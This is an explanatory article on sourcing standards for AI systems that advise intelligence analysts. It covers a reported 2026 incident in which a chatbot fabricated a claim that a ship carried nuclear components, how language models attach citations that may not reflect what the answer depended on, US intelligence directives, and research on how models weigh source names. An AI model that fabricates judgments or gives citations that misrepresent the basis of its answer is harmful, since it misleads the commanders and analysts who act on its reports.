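# Sourcing and attribution standards for AI systems that advise analysts and decision makers

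## What does it mean for an AI adviser's judgment to be sourced?

Sourcing and attribution standards are rules for showing where an assessment's judgments come from. In intelligence work, they require analysts to identify the material behind each judgment, describe its quality and say which of it matters most. US directives set out these requirements in detail for human analysts. Analysts, military staffs and officials now also consult AI systems built on large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of documents to produce text. These systems summarise reports, draft judgments and attach citations. A human analyst's citations normally show what the analyst relied on, but it is much less clear that a language model's citations do the same.

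### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning to intercept the ship, but the report was wrong, and the error came from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the episode for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with it.

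An analyst at Special Operations Command, the headquarters for US special operations forces, had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. That intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The chatbot then "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence in government holdings", according to CNN, as quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Open-source intelligence is material anyone can obtain, and signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other emissions. The chatbot drew its conclusion about nuclear components from this mixture.

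The analyst missed the mistake, used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, suggests that the familiar format made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. That seems plausible, since officers who read such reports every day have learned to assume that somebody checked the contents.

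Two of CNN's four sources described armed personnel preparing to board the ship. One of those two, and one other person, said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials dug deeper into the report only shortly before the operation, and found that AI had generated it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. These details come from the CNN paragraphs reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

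CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the cargo posed any threat, according to Menon (2026) in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific gave CNN no comment. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the wire story in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, soon asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to the matter. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), relies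 on the public reporting, so it adds political weight to the story but no new evidence. It refers to a "potential" hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that a model generates with no sign of doubt.

All of these articles rely on the same four people. The outlets credit CNN, so a careful reader will not count them as separate confirmations, but their retellings introduced small changes. In CNN's wording, three people witnessed the boarding party and the aircraft. In Menon, and in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two *other* people vouch for the aircraft, which makes four. The Jerusalem Post also credits the discovery to a special operations analyst, apparently because it misread the sentence in which CNN named such an analyst as the report's author. Neither error required a chatbot. Readers can find them only because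 the original wording survives and the later articles point to it.

### AI in intelligence analysis

The analyst's use of a chatbot was not unusual. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a tool developed by the CIA. Osiris ran on unclassified and publicly or commercially available data, wrote annotated summaries and let analysts ask follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, thought such models were best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up.

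The agency has since moved AI closer to the judgments themselves. On April 9, 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also announced AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* quotes him as saying that such a tool "won't do the thinking for our analysts", though it will help them write key judgments, make their prose clearer and check drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, and busy readers often read them first and sometimes read nothing else. Ellis said that officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

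It is unclear how much people contributed to that first report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement, while Defense One reports only that the agency used AI to generate it. Neither article quotes Ellis on the point. Semafor quotes a timetable of within two years for the coworkers. The assurance that the tool will not do the thinking is slightly at odds with the plan to have it help draft key judgments, because the first draft of a conclusion tends to determine what later drafts argue about.

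The armed forces are moving at least as fast. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models at all classification levels, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of CNN's story. Officials told CNN that AI tools and safety standards vary across the government. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before the ship incident and that no joint guidelines exist for catching AI mistakes in target selection. The frequency of such errors is not public.

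### How a language model comes to cite a source

A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. The pieces are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. At every step the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For a question *q*, a set of supplied documents *D* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is

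P(answer | *q*, *D*; *θ*) = ∏ₜ p(*y*ₜ | *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁, *q*, *D*; *θ*)

The symbol *θ* stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. Information can enter the formula through the *context* or through *θ*. The context is the text the model receives with the question, including any documents in *D*. The weights hold the model's *parametric memory*, which is what it learned in training and can state without any document. For example, a model can name the capital of France even when *D* is empty, because its weights encode that fact.

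A language model's training data and the documents in its context both influence every token it writes. A sentence about a shipping company looks the same whether the model restated one of ten documents in its context, drew on training text that is two years old, or blended the two into something no single document contains.

*Retrieval-augmented generation* is the usual way of giving a model documents to work from. The system's builders cut a collection into passages and convert each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The software converts each question the same way, finds the passages whose numbers lie closest, and places the best few in the context, often with a label on each. The model is instructed to answer from those passages and cite them. In more elaborate systems, the model runs many successive searches and takes notes as it goes, so a document can influence the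 answer through a summary written twenty steps earlier.

Retrieval gives the model access to recent or secret material that was not in its training data, but it does not switch off parametric memory. An instruction to answer only from the retrieved passages is just more text in the context, and the weights still shape every token.

A citation marker can get into the answer in several ways, and what a reader can infer from the marker depends on how it got there. In the simplest case, the model writes the marker itself, generating a bracketed "2" the same way it generates any other token. Developers can train a model so that its markers usually point to passages that contain the claim. But this training rewards a good match between sentence and passage, which can occur even if the passage played no part in producing the sentence.

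In some systems, the model drafts an answer, and a separate program then adds citation markers by attaching the most similar passage it finds to each sentence. If the program retrieved that passage only after the model wrote the sentence, the passage cannot have influenced the sentence. A model without retrieval can also write a reference from memory, with an author and title, to a work that may not exist.

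The chatbot in the ship episode apparently drew on stored intelligence, so it probably used some form of retrieval, though nobody has published its design. The false claim about the cargo might have come from a misread line in the manifest, from an intercept about another vessel, or from associations in the model's weights between wartime shipping, Iran and nuclear material. It is unclear from CNN's account which of these happened, and an investigator would want to know because each fault needs a different fix.

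### Finding, support and dependence

People who ask whether an AI system's answer is "sourced" may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether the citation leads to a real document that the reader can open. Software can largely guarantee this by allowing only citation markers that match a retrieved passage, although classification or a paywall may still keep some readers out.

People who ask whether an AI adviser's judgment is sourced may be asking whether the cited sources *support* it. A source supports a claim when a reader can find in it what the claim asserts. To check this, a person or another model has to compare the cited passage with the claim. Researchers have measured how often AI citations fail this check.

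Or they may be asking about *dependence*. An answer depends on a source if removing the source would change the answer. In the notation above, this means comparing the answer to *q* given *D* with the answer to *q* given *D* without document *d*. Only changes in substance count, since a model may word the same judgment differently each time it runs. Dependence describes how the system behaved and doesn't measure quality, since an answer can depend entirely on a forged document.

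Suppose an analyst asks which company operates a container terminal. The system retrieves a notice that the port authority issued this month and answers that Company A operates it, citing the notice. The analyst opens the notice, which does name Company A as the operator. But the same fact appeared many times in the model's training data, and the model would have given the same answer without the notice. This is a *post-rationalised citation*, one whose source supports the claim but played no part in producing it.

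In this case the answer is correct and the analyst comes to no harm. But the analyst may infer from the citation that the answer is as current as the notice and will change when the notice does. If Company B takes over next year and the system still answers from memory, an analyst who makes that inference will take an outdated answer to be current. The same problem arises when an agency discovers that a source was lying and has to work out which of its past judgments to withdraw. If it relies on citations, it will flag judgments that never depended on the source. It may also miss some that did, because a document can influence an answer without being cited.

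For settled facts that anyone can check, it seems enough for a cited source to support the claim, even if the adviser didn't rely on it. Nobody minds when a chemist cites a handbook for a boiling point learned years ago, though the handbook played no part in the answer. Human analysts surely do the same at times, forming a view first and looking for references later. For settled facts, requiring an adviser to cite only sources it relied on would take effort and gain little.

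Checking citations is less useful for judgments because an intelligence judgment usually goes beyond what any one document contains, so no single passage may support it. Suppose a report concludes that a ship is carrying nuclear components, and its endnotes cite the manifest for the listed goods, an intercept for the port of call and a public website for the owner. Each source could support the fact it is cited for and the conclusion could still be false, because the error was in the inference from those facts. A commander deciding whether to board needs to know what that inference rested on. If the conclusion depends on a single ambiguous intercept, it makes sense to order another look at the intercept. If the model would reach the same conclusion without any of the documents, the conclusion came from the model's memory, and the endnotes don't show its basis.

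The three questions also differ in who can answer them. Any reader with the report and access to the files can look up a source and compare it with the claim. But a reader can't tell from the report, however good its endnotes, whether the judgment depended on that source. To test this, someone has to ask the system the same question with the same documents except that one, and see whether the judgment changes.

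## What must a human intelligence analyst say about sources?

Two US directives govern what an intelligence analyst must say about sources. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, issued both in 2015. *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203) sets standards for all analysis, including how to describe sources. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) specifies what citations and source descriptions must contain. Each replaced a 2007 version, and both stem from the US assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

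### Curveball and the Iraq estimate

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In it, they judged that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. Nearly all the evidence for this came from one man, an Iraqi engineer in Germany codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, but kept American officers from interviewing him. The estimate also drew on other human sources, including one whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator months earlier. Readers could not tell how heavily the judgment about mobile plants depended on Curveball.

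*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) recounts an exchange that a Senate investigation later uncovered. The only US intelligence official who had met Curveball told the CIA that he doubted the man's credibility. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". The deputy chief may well have been right that the decision to invade did not depend on Curveball, but the written judgment about mobile plants depended on him almost completely.

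Much of the scholarship that Marcoci and colleagues review blames policymakers more than analysts for the Iraq failure. If that is right, better endnotes would not have prevented the war. But they could have shown members of Congress, who received the estimate before voting on the use of force, that one of its most alarming claims came from a single unexamined source.

Congress passed an intelligence reform law in December 2004 that provides for regular reviews of finished intelligence. The reviews should check whether products "properly describe the quality and reliability of underlying sources", according to the statute as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Assignment of Responsibilities Relating to Analytic Integrity*. In March 2005, a presidential commission on weapons intelligence, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, described the Curveball failure in detail and recommended that finished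 intelligence include citations so that readers could check particular statements. ODNI issued the first Directive 203 in June 2007 and the first Directive 206 that October.

### What the directives require

Directive 203 requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine "tradecraft" standards. The first is that a product should identify the sources and methods behind its judgments and describe what affects their quality. Another assigns fixed probability ranges to words of likelihood, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely". Analysts may also state their confidence in the basis for a judgment, but they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A third standard requires analysts to separate reported information from their own assumptions and judgments.

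Directive 206 turns the sourcing standard into specific elements. It applies to product types that each agency designates, where the analysis rests mostly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), a later directive, requires all analytic products to follow the same sourcing rules. The elements differ in how binding they are:

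| Element | What the analyst provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | A numbered endnote that lets a reader find the source | Mandatory |
| Source descriptor | A short account of what makes the source more or less credible | Mandatory, preferably in the main text and otherwise in the endnote |
| Most original source | A citation to the source closest to the information's origin, in a usable form | "Should" |
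| Source summary statement | A paragraph on the strengths and weaknesses of the whole source base | "Strongly encouraged" |
| Appended reference citation | Background material, in a separate list after the endnotes | Optional |
| Record of a source that may vanish | A stored record, usually for at least one year | Mandatory |

The endnote must name the source's originator and give an identifier precise enough to retrieve the source. It also gives the title, date, any page number, and the classification of both the document and the information taken from it. An analyst can leave out some of these details if they would make the endnote more highly classified than the text, as long as a reader with the right access can still find the source. If a reader who opened the source wouldn't see why it matters, the analyst must explain why in the product.

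Analysts should preferably cite the most original source rather than a retelling. An analyst writing about the Chinese ship would cite CNN's story, not the newspapers that repeated it. This keeps out errors introduced in the retelling and makes it harder to count one origin several times.

A source descriptor can cover the source's access, motives, expertise and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance of deliberate deception. Analysts can write their own descriptors for most public sources. For intelligence and diplomatic sources, they must derive the descriptor from the source report, and flag and explain any substantial change. This stops analysts from making a secret source sound better than the original report did, but if the agency that handles the source leaves its doubts out of the report, the descriptor will probably omit them too. In Curveball's case, for example,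 the doubts of the one American official who had met him reached the CIA in a private message.

When an agency cites a source that may disappear, such as an internet posting, a phone call, a chat transcript or a briefing, Directive 206 requires it to keep a record of the source for at least one year. For products whose judgments remain valid for a stated period, such as National Intelligence Estimates, the agency must keep the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. These limits are fairly short, so an investigator who returns to an ordinary report after two years may find that the agency no longer has a record of a web page cited in it.

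In a crisis, an agency can send out a product without full sourcing if it reissues the product with the sourcing within 30 days. A commander may have acted on the first version long before then. When an agency releases a product to the public, it removes the sourcing altogether.

### The dependence test in Directive 206

Directive 206 requires a numbered endnote when the text names a source directly, as in "according to the port authority", or when a specific aspect of the analysis "depends on a source". The aspects it lists are judgments, assessments, estimates, alternative views and confidence levels. The rule for human analysts therefore already refers to dependence, and finding a document that agrees with a judgment does not by itself require a citation.

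A matching rule covers material that the judgment did not need. If information "does not expressly affect or support a specific aspect or outcome of analysis", and the text doesn't name it, the analyst may not give it a numbered endnote. The analyst can leave it out or put it in an appended reference citation, with a short explanation of why it is there. Analysts may not use the appended list just to show how widely they read. If they follow these rules, a reader can treat the numbered endnotes as the basis of the analysis and everything after them as background.

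The directive neither requires nor plainly forbids post-rationalised citations, though. In these, an analyst reaches a judgment and then cites a report found afterwards that agrees with it. The judgment doesn't depend on the report, so the directive doesn't require an endnote. But the report supports the judgment, so it isn't mere background, and the ban on numbering background material doesn't clearly apply.

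Directive 206 also doesn't define "depends" or provide a way to check the analyst's answer. Only the analyst can say whether the judgment would have been different without the source, and people's accounts of their own reasoning are often unreliable.

### A model source summary statement

In an invented example, storm damage has closed a foreign port, and an analyst judges that "the port will reopen within 30 days". The judgment rests on four sources. S1 is a human source with direct access, an official who has seen the repair schedule. S2 is satellite imagery of the port. S3 and S4 are press reports that appear independent of each other.

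Each source gets a numbered endnote. The descriptor for S1 might read "a port official with direct access to the repair schedule, whose earlier reports proved accurate, but who has an interest in the port's reputation". Directive 203 also requires a word of likelihood, so the product would state that the port will *likely* reopen within 30 days, and give the analyst's confidence in a separate sentence. The source summary statement could then read:

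> We base our judgment on one human source, satellite imagery and two press reports. The human source (S1) matters most because only S1 has seen the repair schedule. Without S1, we would still expect the port to reopen, but we would not give a date. Imagery from this week (S2) shows crews clearing the channel and repairing cranes. It corroborates S1's account of the work, and a port engineer who reviewed it found the pace of repairs consistent with S1's schedule, but it cannot show when the work will end. Two press reports (S3 and S4) also predict a reopening within the month. They appear independent, since they come from different outlets and neither credits the other, but we give them little weight because neither names its source. We have no conflicting reporting. The main weakness in our judgment is that the date comes from one person, who may want the port to look ready.

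This statement covers what Directive 206 recommends: the strengths and weaknesses of the source base, the most important sources, any meaningful agreement or conflict between sources, and the outside expertise used. Many real statements are presumably shorter. A statement that said only "This assessment draws on human reporting, imagery and press" would also be accurate, but a busy reader would count four sources that agree and feel reassured.

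The third sentence of the model statement identifies S1 as a key source by describing how the judgment would change without it. The directive doesn't call for that sentence. An analyst could write only that S1 is the most important source, but the reader wouldn't know what would be left of the judgment if S1 were wrong.

### Heuer's sensitivity step

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who studied how analysts go wrong, had recommended asking that question well before the Iraq estimate. His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes an eight-step method for choosing between competing explanations. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, then marks in a grid which evidence fits which explanation. In the sixth step, the analyst asks how sensitive the conclusion is to a few critical items of evidence, and what would follow if those items were wrong, misleading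 or open to another reading. If the conclusion would change, the analyst goes back and checks them, perhaps by rereading the original report or asking again about a source's motives.

In the port example, the critical item is S1's report. If S1 misread the schedule, the analyst loses the date and must rely on the imagery and the press. But suppose the port authority told S1 to pass on a false date so that shipping companies would keep their bookings. The false date would then be evidence that repairs are going badly, and the analyst should expect a later reopening than if S1 had never reported. Assuming a source is false can therefore lead to a different answer from assuming it is absent.

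Directive 203 comes close to Heuer's step. It says that products should explain what would happen to their judgments "if assumptions prove to be incorrect" and how far a judgment depends on its assumptions. It has no equivalent rule for sources. An analyst could treat "S1 is telling the truth" as an assumption and apply the rule to it, but the directive does not require this.

Heuer's step is also hard to do alone. An analyst who has read S1's report will look at the imagery with a 30-day schedule in mind. A colleague who has never seen the report could judge the other three sources without that expectation, but this would take a second analyst's time.

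The evidence that such methods work is thin. Marcoci and colleagues cite a review of 12 structured techniques from a US government handbook, including Heuer's method. Researchers had tested only six of the 12, only three of those in credible studies, and only one worked consistently. The case for the sensitivity step therefore rests mostly on its logic, which seems sound to me, though limited.

### British standards

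British standards are similar but more general. The Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war, which reported in 2016, recommended that analysts "identify and accurately describe the confidence and robustness of the evidence base", as quoted by Marcoci and colleagues, and that they separate fact from opinion. It also warned that constant repetition can turn a supposition into a certainty. British analysts use an official scale of probability words much like the one in Directive 203. British forces, like others in NATO, can also use the Admiralty code, which grades a source with a letter and its report with a number.

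These recommendations describe what a good assessment should convey. Unlike Directive 206, they don't specify an endnote format, when analysts must cite a source or how long they must keep it. A British analyst could follow all of them without telling the reader which judgment depends on which source.

### Compliance

The US agencies do not publish figures on how often analysts follow either directive. ODNI grades a sample of each agency's products against Directive 203, using a four-point scale for each standard. *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024), a paper from the intelligence agencies' own university, reports that quality has improved steadily under this system. It cites a 2011 journal article for that claim, which is weak evidence about recent years. Bishop also describes critics who find the standards too elementary to improve analysis much, though many of them accept that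 the standards are better than what came before.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) covers four military organisations in more detail. The Army, Marine Corps and Navy intelligence centers kept their review boards running at a reduced level during the COVID-19 pandemic. US Cyber Command held no review boards between March 2020 and March 2023. New analysts at the three centers, and new military analysts at Cyber Command, received no training in Directive 203 during the pandemic. No rule sets a minimum number of products to review, and the published report redacts the number the boards did review. The inspectors examined training and review programs, so their findings don't show whether the endnotes in products were correct.

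The false report about the Chinese ship came from Special Operations Command, a combatant command, and combatant commands are not members of the intelligence community. A Pentagon instruction extends Directive 203's standards to them, but the Department of Defense Inspector General found no formal requirement for them to review their own products. The Pentagon agreed to provide guidance on this, but it is unclear whether that guidance was in force by the spring of 2026.

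In December 2025, Congress ended the yearly briefing on ODNI's product reviews and added a yearly survey of intelligence staff about analytic objectivity, according to the statute's amendment notes in PolicyRisk. ODNI must still report each year on complaints about the standards made to the agencies' ombudsmen, a requirement that expires in December 2027. Complaints and surveys can reveal political pressure, but they seem less likely to reveal a misleading endnote, because staff may never notice it.

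Section 603 of a pending bill would instead write Directive 203 into law, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, agencies would also have to create evaluation metrics, use them in performance reviews and report the results to Congress. The committee's description of the section does not mention Directive 206, so the "depends on a source" test would apparently remain a policy that ODNI can change.

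### How consistently reviewers apply Directive 203

Grades are useful only if different reviewers give the same product similar grades. Marcoci and colleagues ran what they describe as the first experiments on whether reviewers do. They gave 41 postgraduate students in London a lightly simplified version of ODNI's rating scale, with eight of the nine standards. The students graded 27 reports on invented reasoning problems, with three students per report.

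The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which normally runs from 0 to 1. It is high when scores vary mainly because the reports differ rather than because the raters disagree. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.60 are good. Without training, the students' agreement was 0.29 when all standards counted equally, and about zero when evidence and reasoning counted more.

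In a second experiment, 36 other students spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on grades for a practice report, then graded 13 of the reports that had produced the least agreement before. For the ten reports with three raters, agreement rose to 0.61 with equal weights and 0.49 with the weighted system. The scores' correlation with those of experts who knew the problems well also rose, from 0.29 to 0.61 under equal weights. These results are encouraging for so little training, but the samples were small, and the 95 percent confidence interval around the 0.61 for agreement runs from below zero to 0.89.

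Training helped more with some standards than others. Raters agreed more about how reports expressed uncertainty and handled alternatives, but Marcoci and colleagues still found substantial disagreement about how well reports described their sources. This is the study's most important result for sourcing rules, because Directive 206 exists to support the standard on describing sources.

A larger test in Melbourne pointed the same way. Fifteen raters had two hours of training and then graded 64 reports. The reliability of a single rater was 0.37, which is poor, while the average of three raters reached 0.61. Averaging helps because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one rater has reliability *r*, the standard formula for the average of *k* raters is

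*R*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For *r* = 0.37 and *k* = 3 this gives 0.64, close to the test result. ODNI already has two evaluators review each product and a third check the result, so its grades are probably more reliable than one person's. The Melbourne raters also complained that the sourcing standard combined several qualities in one score, and that reports earned credit on the scale for including a feature even when it was done poorly.

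Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that their grades are right. In *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, van Gelder (2019) points out that there is no independent measure of a real product's quality to compare the grades with. The London experiments could use expert scores because their problems were self-contained puzzles with known solutions, which real intelligence questions seldom are. A reviewer could also give the port assessment top marks for sourcing because it has four endnotes, a descriptor for S1 and a clear summary statement, even if the analyst had settled on 30 days before reading any of the four sources.

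## How are sources graded, and can an AI system do the grading?

Directive 206 requires US analysts to describe a source in words. Before analysts use an incoming report, NATO forces and many other services also grade it with a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed this system, called the Admiralty code, during the Second World War.

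### The Admiralty code

| Grade | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts, and a mostly accurate record |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubts, but accurate reports in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Serious doubts, with occasional accurate reports |
| E | Unreliable | A record that deserves no confidence |
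| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No record to go on |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Independent sources report the same thing |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed, but fits what is known |
| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed, and fits some of what is known |
| 4 | Doubtful | Possible, but with little to back it |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier information or established patterns |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing to compare it with |

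The labels vary a little between editions, and older US Army manuals call the number "accuracy". F and 6 mean "cannot be judged" rather than the lowest grade. Even an excellent source gets an F on a first report, because it has no track record yet.

Graders should judge the source's reliability (the letter) separately from the report's credibility (the number) because a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth and an honest source can be deceived. If a source's reputation raises both grades, a reader who looks at both will count the same evidence twice. Separate grades are also easier to correct. If an agency catches a source lying, it can lower the letter on all of that source's reports without changing any number that rests on other evidence.

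In the invented example above, a port official reports that the closed port will reopen within 30 days. The official has a good record but an interest in the port's reputation, so a B for reliability seems right. The satellite imagery fits the date but cannot confirm it, so the information is probably true, which is a 2, and the report is graded B2.

A second report comes from a shipping forum account, opened last week, that says the port has already reopened. The account has no track record, so the letter is F. This week's imagery shows crews still clearing the channel, so the number is 5. If the same account posts a month later that a tanker has docked, and new imagery shows the tanker, that report would be an F1 or close to it, because one confirmed post is hardly a track record.

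### Grades and confidence levels

A source grade describes one report, while the confidence level that Directive 203 allows describes the basis for a whole judgment, which may draw on many reports and on the analyst's own reasoning. An A1 report that the port has four cranes is almost no help in estimating when the port will reopen, so an analyst could hold several A1 reports and still have low confidence in a date. But three C3 reports from people who have never met can justify more confidence than any one of them would.

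The code has no rule for combining grades, which causes trouble when an AI system writes the summary. If a model blends a B2 intercept with an F6 website in one sentence, as the chatbot in the ship episode blended secret and public material, the sentence has no grade of its own. A reader can recover the original grades only if the system links each claim to its report.

### How people use the scale

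J. D. Baker and two colleagues tested the code in a US Army field exercise and published the results in 1968. Samet summarises them in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975). Fewer than half of the reports carried grades. Of the grades that officers assigned, 87 percent paired a letter with the number in the same position on its scale (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and B2 alone made up 74 percent.

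Some of that pattern may be genuine, since reliable sources tend to send true reports. But three quarters of the reports are unlikely to have deserved the same grade. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence analysis, suggested in 2019 that B2 is a comfortable choice because it lets the grader vouch for a report without sounding overconfident.

Baker and a colleague compared the grades that officers on an intelligence course gave with the grades their school considered correct. The officers' letter grades differed from the school's about 15 percent of the time, and their number grades differed 49 percent of the time. A flow chart of simple questions did not improve the officers' grading.

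Samet's own study examined how officers interpreted grades that someone else had assigned. The subjects were 37 Army captains near the end of a career course in military intelligence, who completed the main tasks twice, two weeks apart. Samet excluded another 12 for incoherent answers, so the published figures probably make the scale look better than it is.

In one task, the captains saw only one part of a grade and estimated how likely each value of the other part was. Ten of the 37 treated the letter and number as independent, as the Army manual implied they should. The other 27 expected them to match. When asked directly, 24 captains said they could not truly judge the two parts independently.

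In another task, the captains gave the probability that a report with each grade was true. These are their average answers, in percent:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 96 | 92 | 87 | 81 | 75 |
| **2** | 86 | 81 | 74 | 64 | 56 |
| **3** | 74 | 67 | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| **4** | 55 | 48 | 42 | 32 | 24 |
| **5** | 38 | 31 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

The credibility number mattered more than the reliability letter. Moving down one step in credibility lowered the estimate by about 15 points on average, and moving down one step in reliability lowered it by about 7. The captains also compared 100 pairs of reports in which one had the better letter and the other the better number. They chose the report with the better number 72 percent of the time in the first session and 78 percent in the second.

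The captains mostly agreed on how to rank the 25 grades, with an average correlation of 0.89 between any two of them, but they disagreed about what probabilities the grades implied. "Fairly reliable" (grade C) meant a 40 percent chance of truth to one captain and 80 percent to another. A commander who will act only on reports at least 60 percent likely to be true therefore can't tell from a C whether to act.

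More recent research has tested whether analysts interpret the same grade the same way each time they see it. *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) found that analysts repeated their own estimates more closely for grades whose parts agree, such as A1 and E5, than for grades whose parts conflict, such as A5 and E1, but its samples were small. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), including three of the same researchers, tested this again with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public.

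The pattern did not hold under a new error measure. Analysts were *least* consistent on grades whose parts agree and most consistent on in-between grades such as A3. Kelly's team suspected that the earlier measure had produced the pattern, because it gave lower error scores to pairs of extreme answers, and A1 and E5 attract extreme answers. But the new measure mildly penalises extreme answers, so it may be biased in the opposite direction. It seems unsettled whether grades whose parts conflict make analysts less consistent.

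Kelly and colleagues also found that the weight analysts gave the letter and the number depended on the question. When asked how *accurate* the information was likely to be, analysts rated E1 slightly above A5. When asked how *trustworthy* it was, they rated A5 higher, and they also favored the report with the better letter in the other two comparisons of this kind. Both questions were about the information, but the word "trustworthy" apparently made analysts think about who had supplied it.

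Samet concluded that the Army should replace the code with a single number for the chance that a report is true, and 21 of the 37 captains liked the idea of a single scale. A single number would be easier to read and to use in software, but a reader who later learned that the source had lied could not tell how much of a 70 percent rating came from the source's reputation. Samet would have kept a separate record of each source's reliability for the people who manage collection, but that would not help the reader of an old report.

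### What language models do with a source's name

A language model in a retrieval system often sees a publisher's name next to the text, and researchers have asked whether the name changes what the model does. In an early study from 2024, Alexander Wan and two colleagues gave models web pages that disagreed about contested questions. A page's relevance to the question influenced the models most, while features that people look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect.

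Later work found that models do respond to outlets' names. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models from six providers. They showed each model two versions of a news story with the same meaning, attached a different outlet to each, and asked which met higher journalistic standards. They varied the order to cancel out any habit of picking the first option. A model that judged only the text would pick each outlet about half the time. Several models instead showed strong, predictable preferences, and where preferences were strong, different models ranked the outlets similarly.

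Some of this behaviour is sensible. Models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for medical papers and 19 percent for computer vision papers. Other results are harder to defend. Some models favoured outlets with fewer followers, while others favoured those with more. Models also valued an outlet's age differently depending on whether the text gave its age in years or its founding date.

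GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time when it was identified by its full name, but only 53 percent when it was identified by its handle on the social network X. The model apparently responded to the text of the name and did not reliably connect it to the organisation. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit this. In a test with real articles from a news aggregator, models chose stories largely by outlet, and instructions to disregard the source mostly failed.

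News outlets have real reputations, so a preference for one may reflect something true that the model learned in training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed that possibility by inventing the sources. They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, each fact as plausible as its rival, and credited them to made-up newspapers, government agencies, social media users and private individuals. Then they measured how far these labels changed the answers of 13 openly available models:

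preference = P(answer A | facts with sources) − P(answer A | facts without sources)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 without labels and 0.70 when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 0.20. The researchers tested every pair in both orders. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and governments ranked first overall, followed by newspapers. All 13 favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. They also favoured a fact with any source over the same kind of fact marked "No source available".

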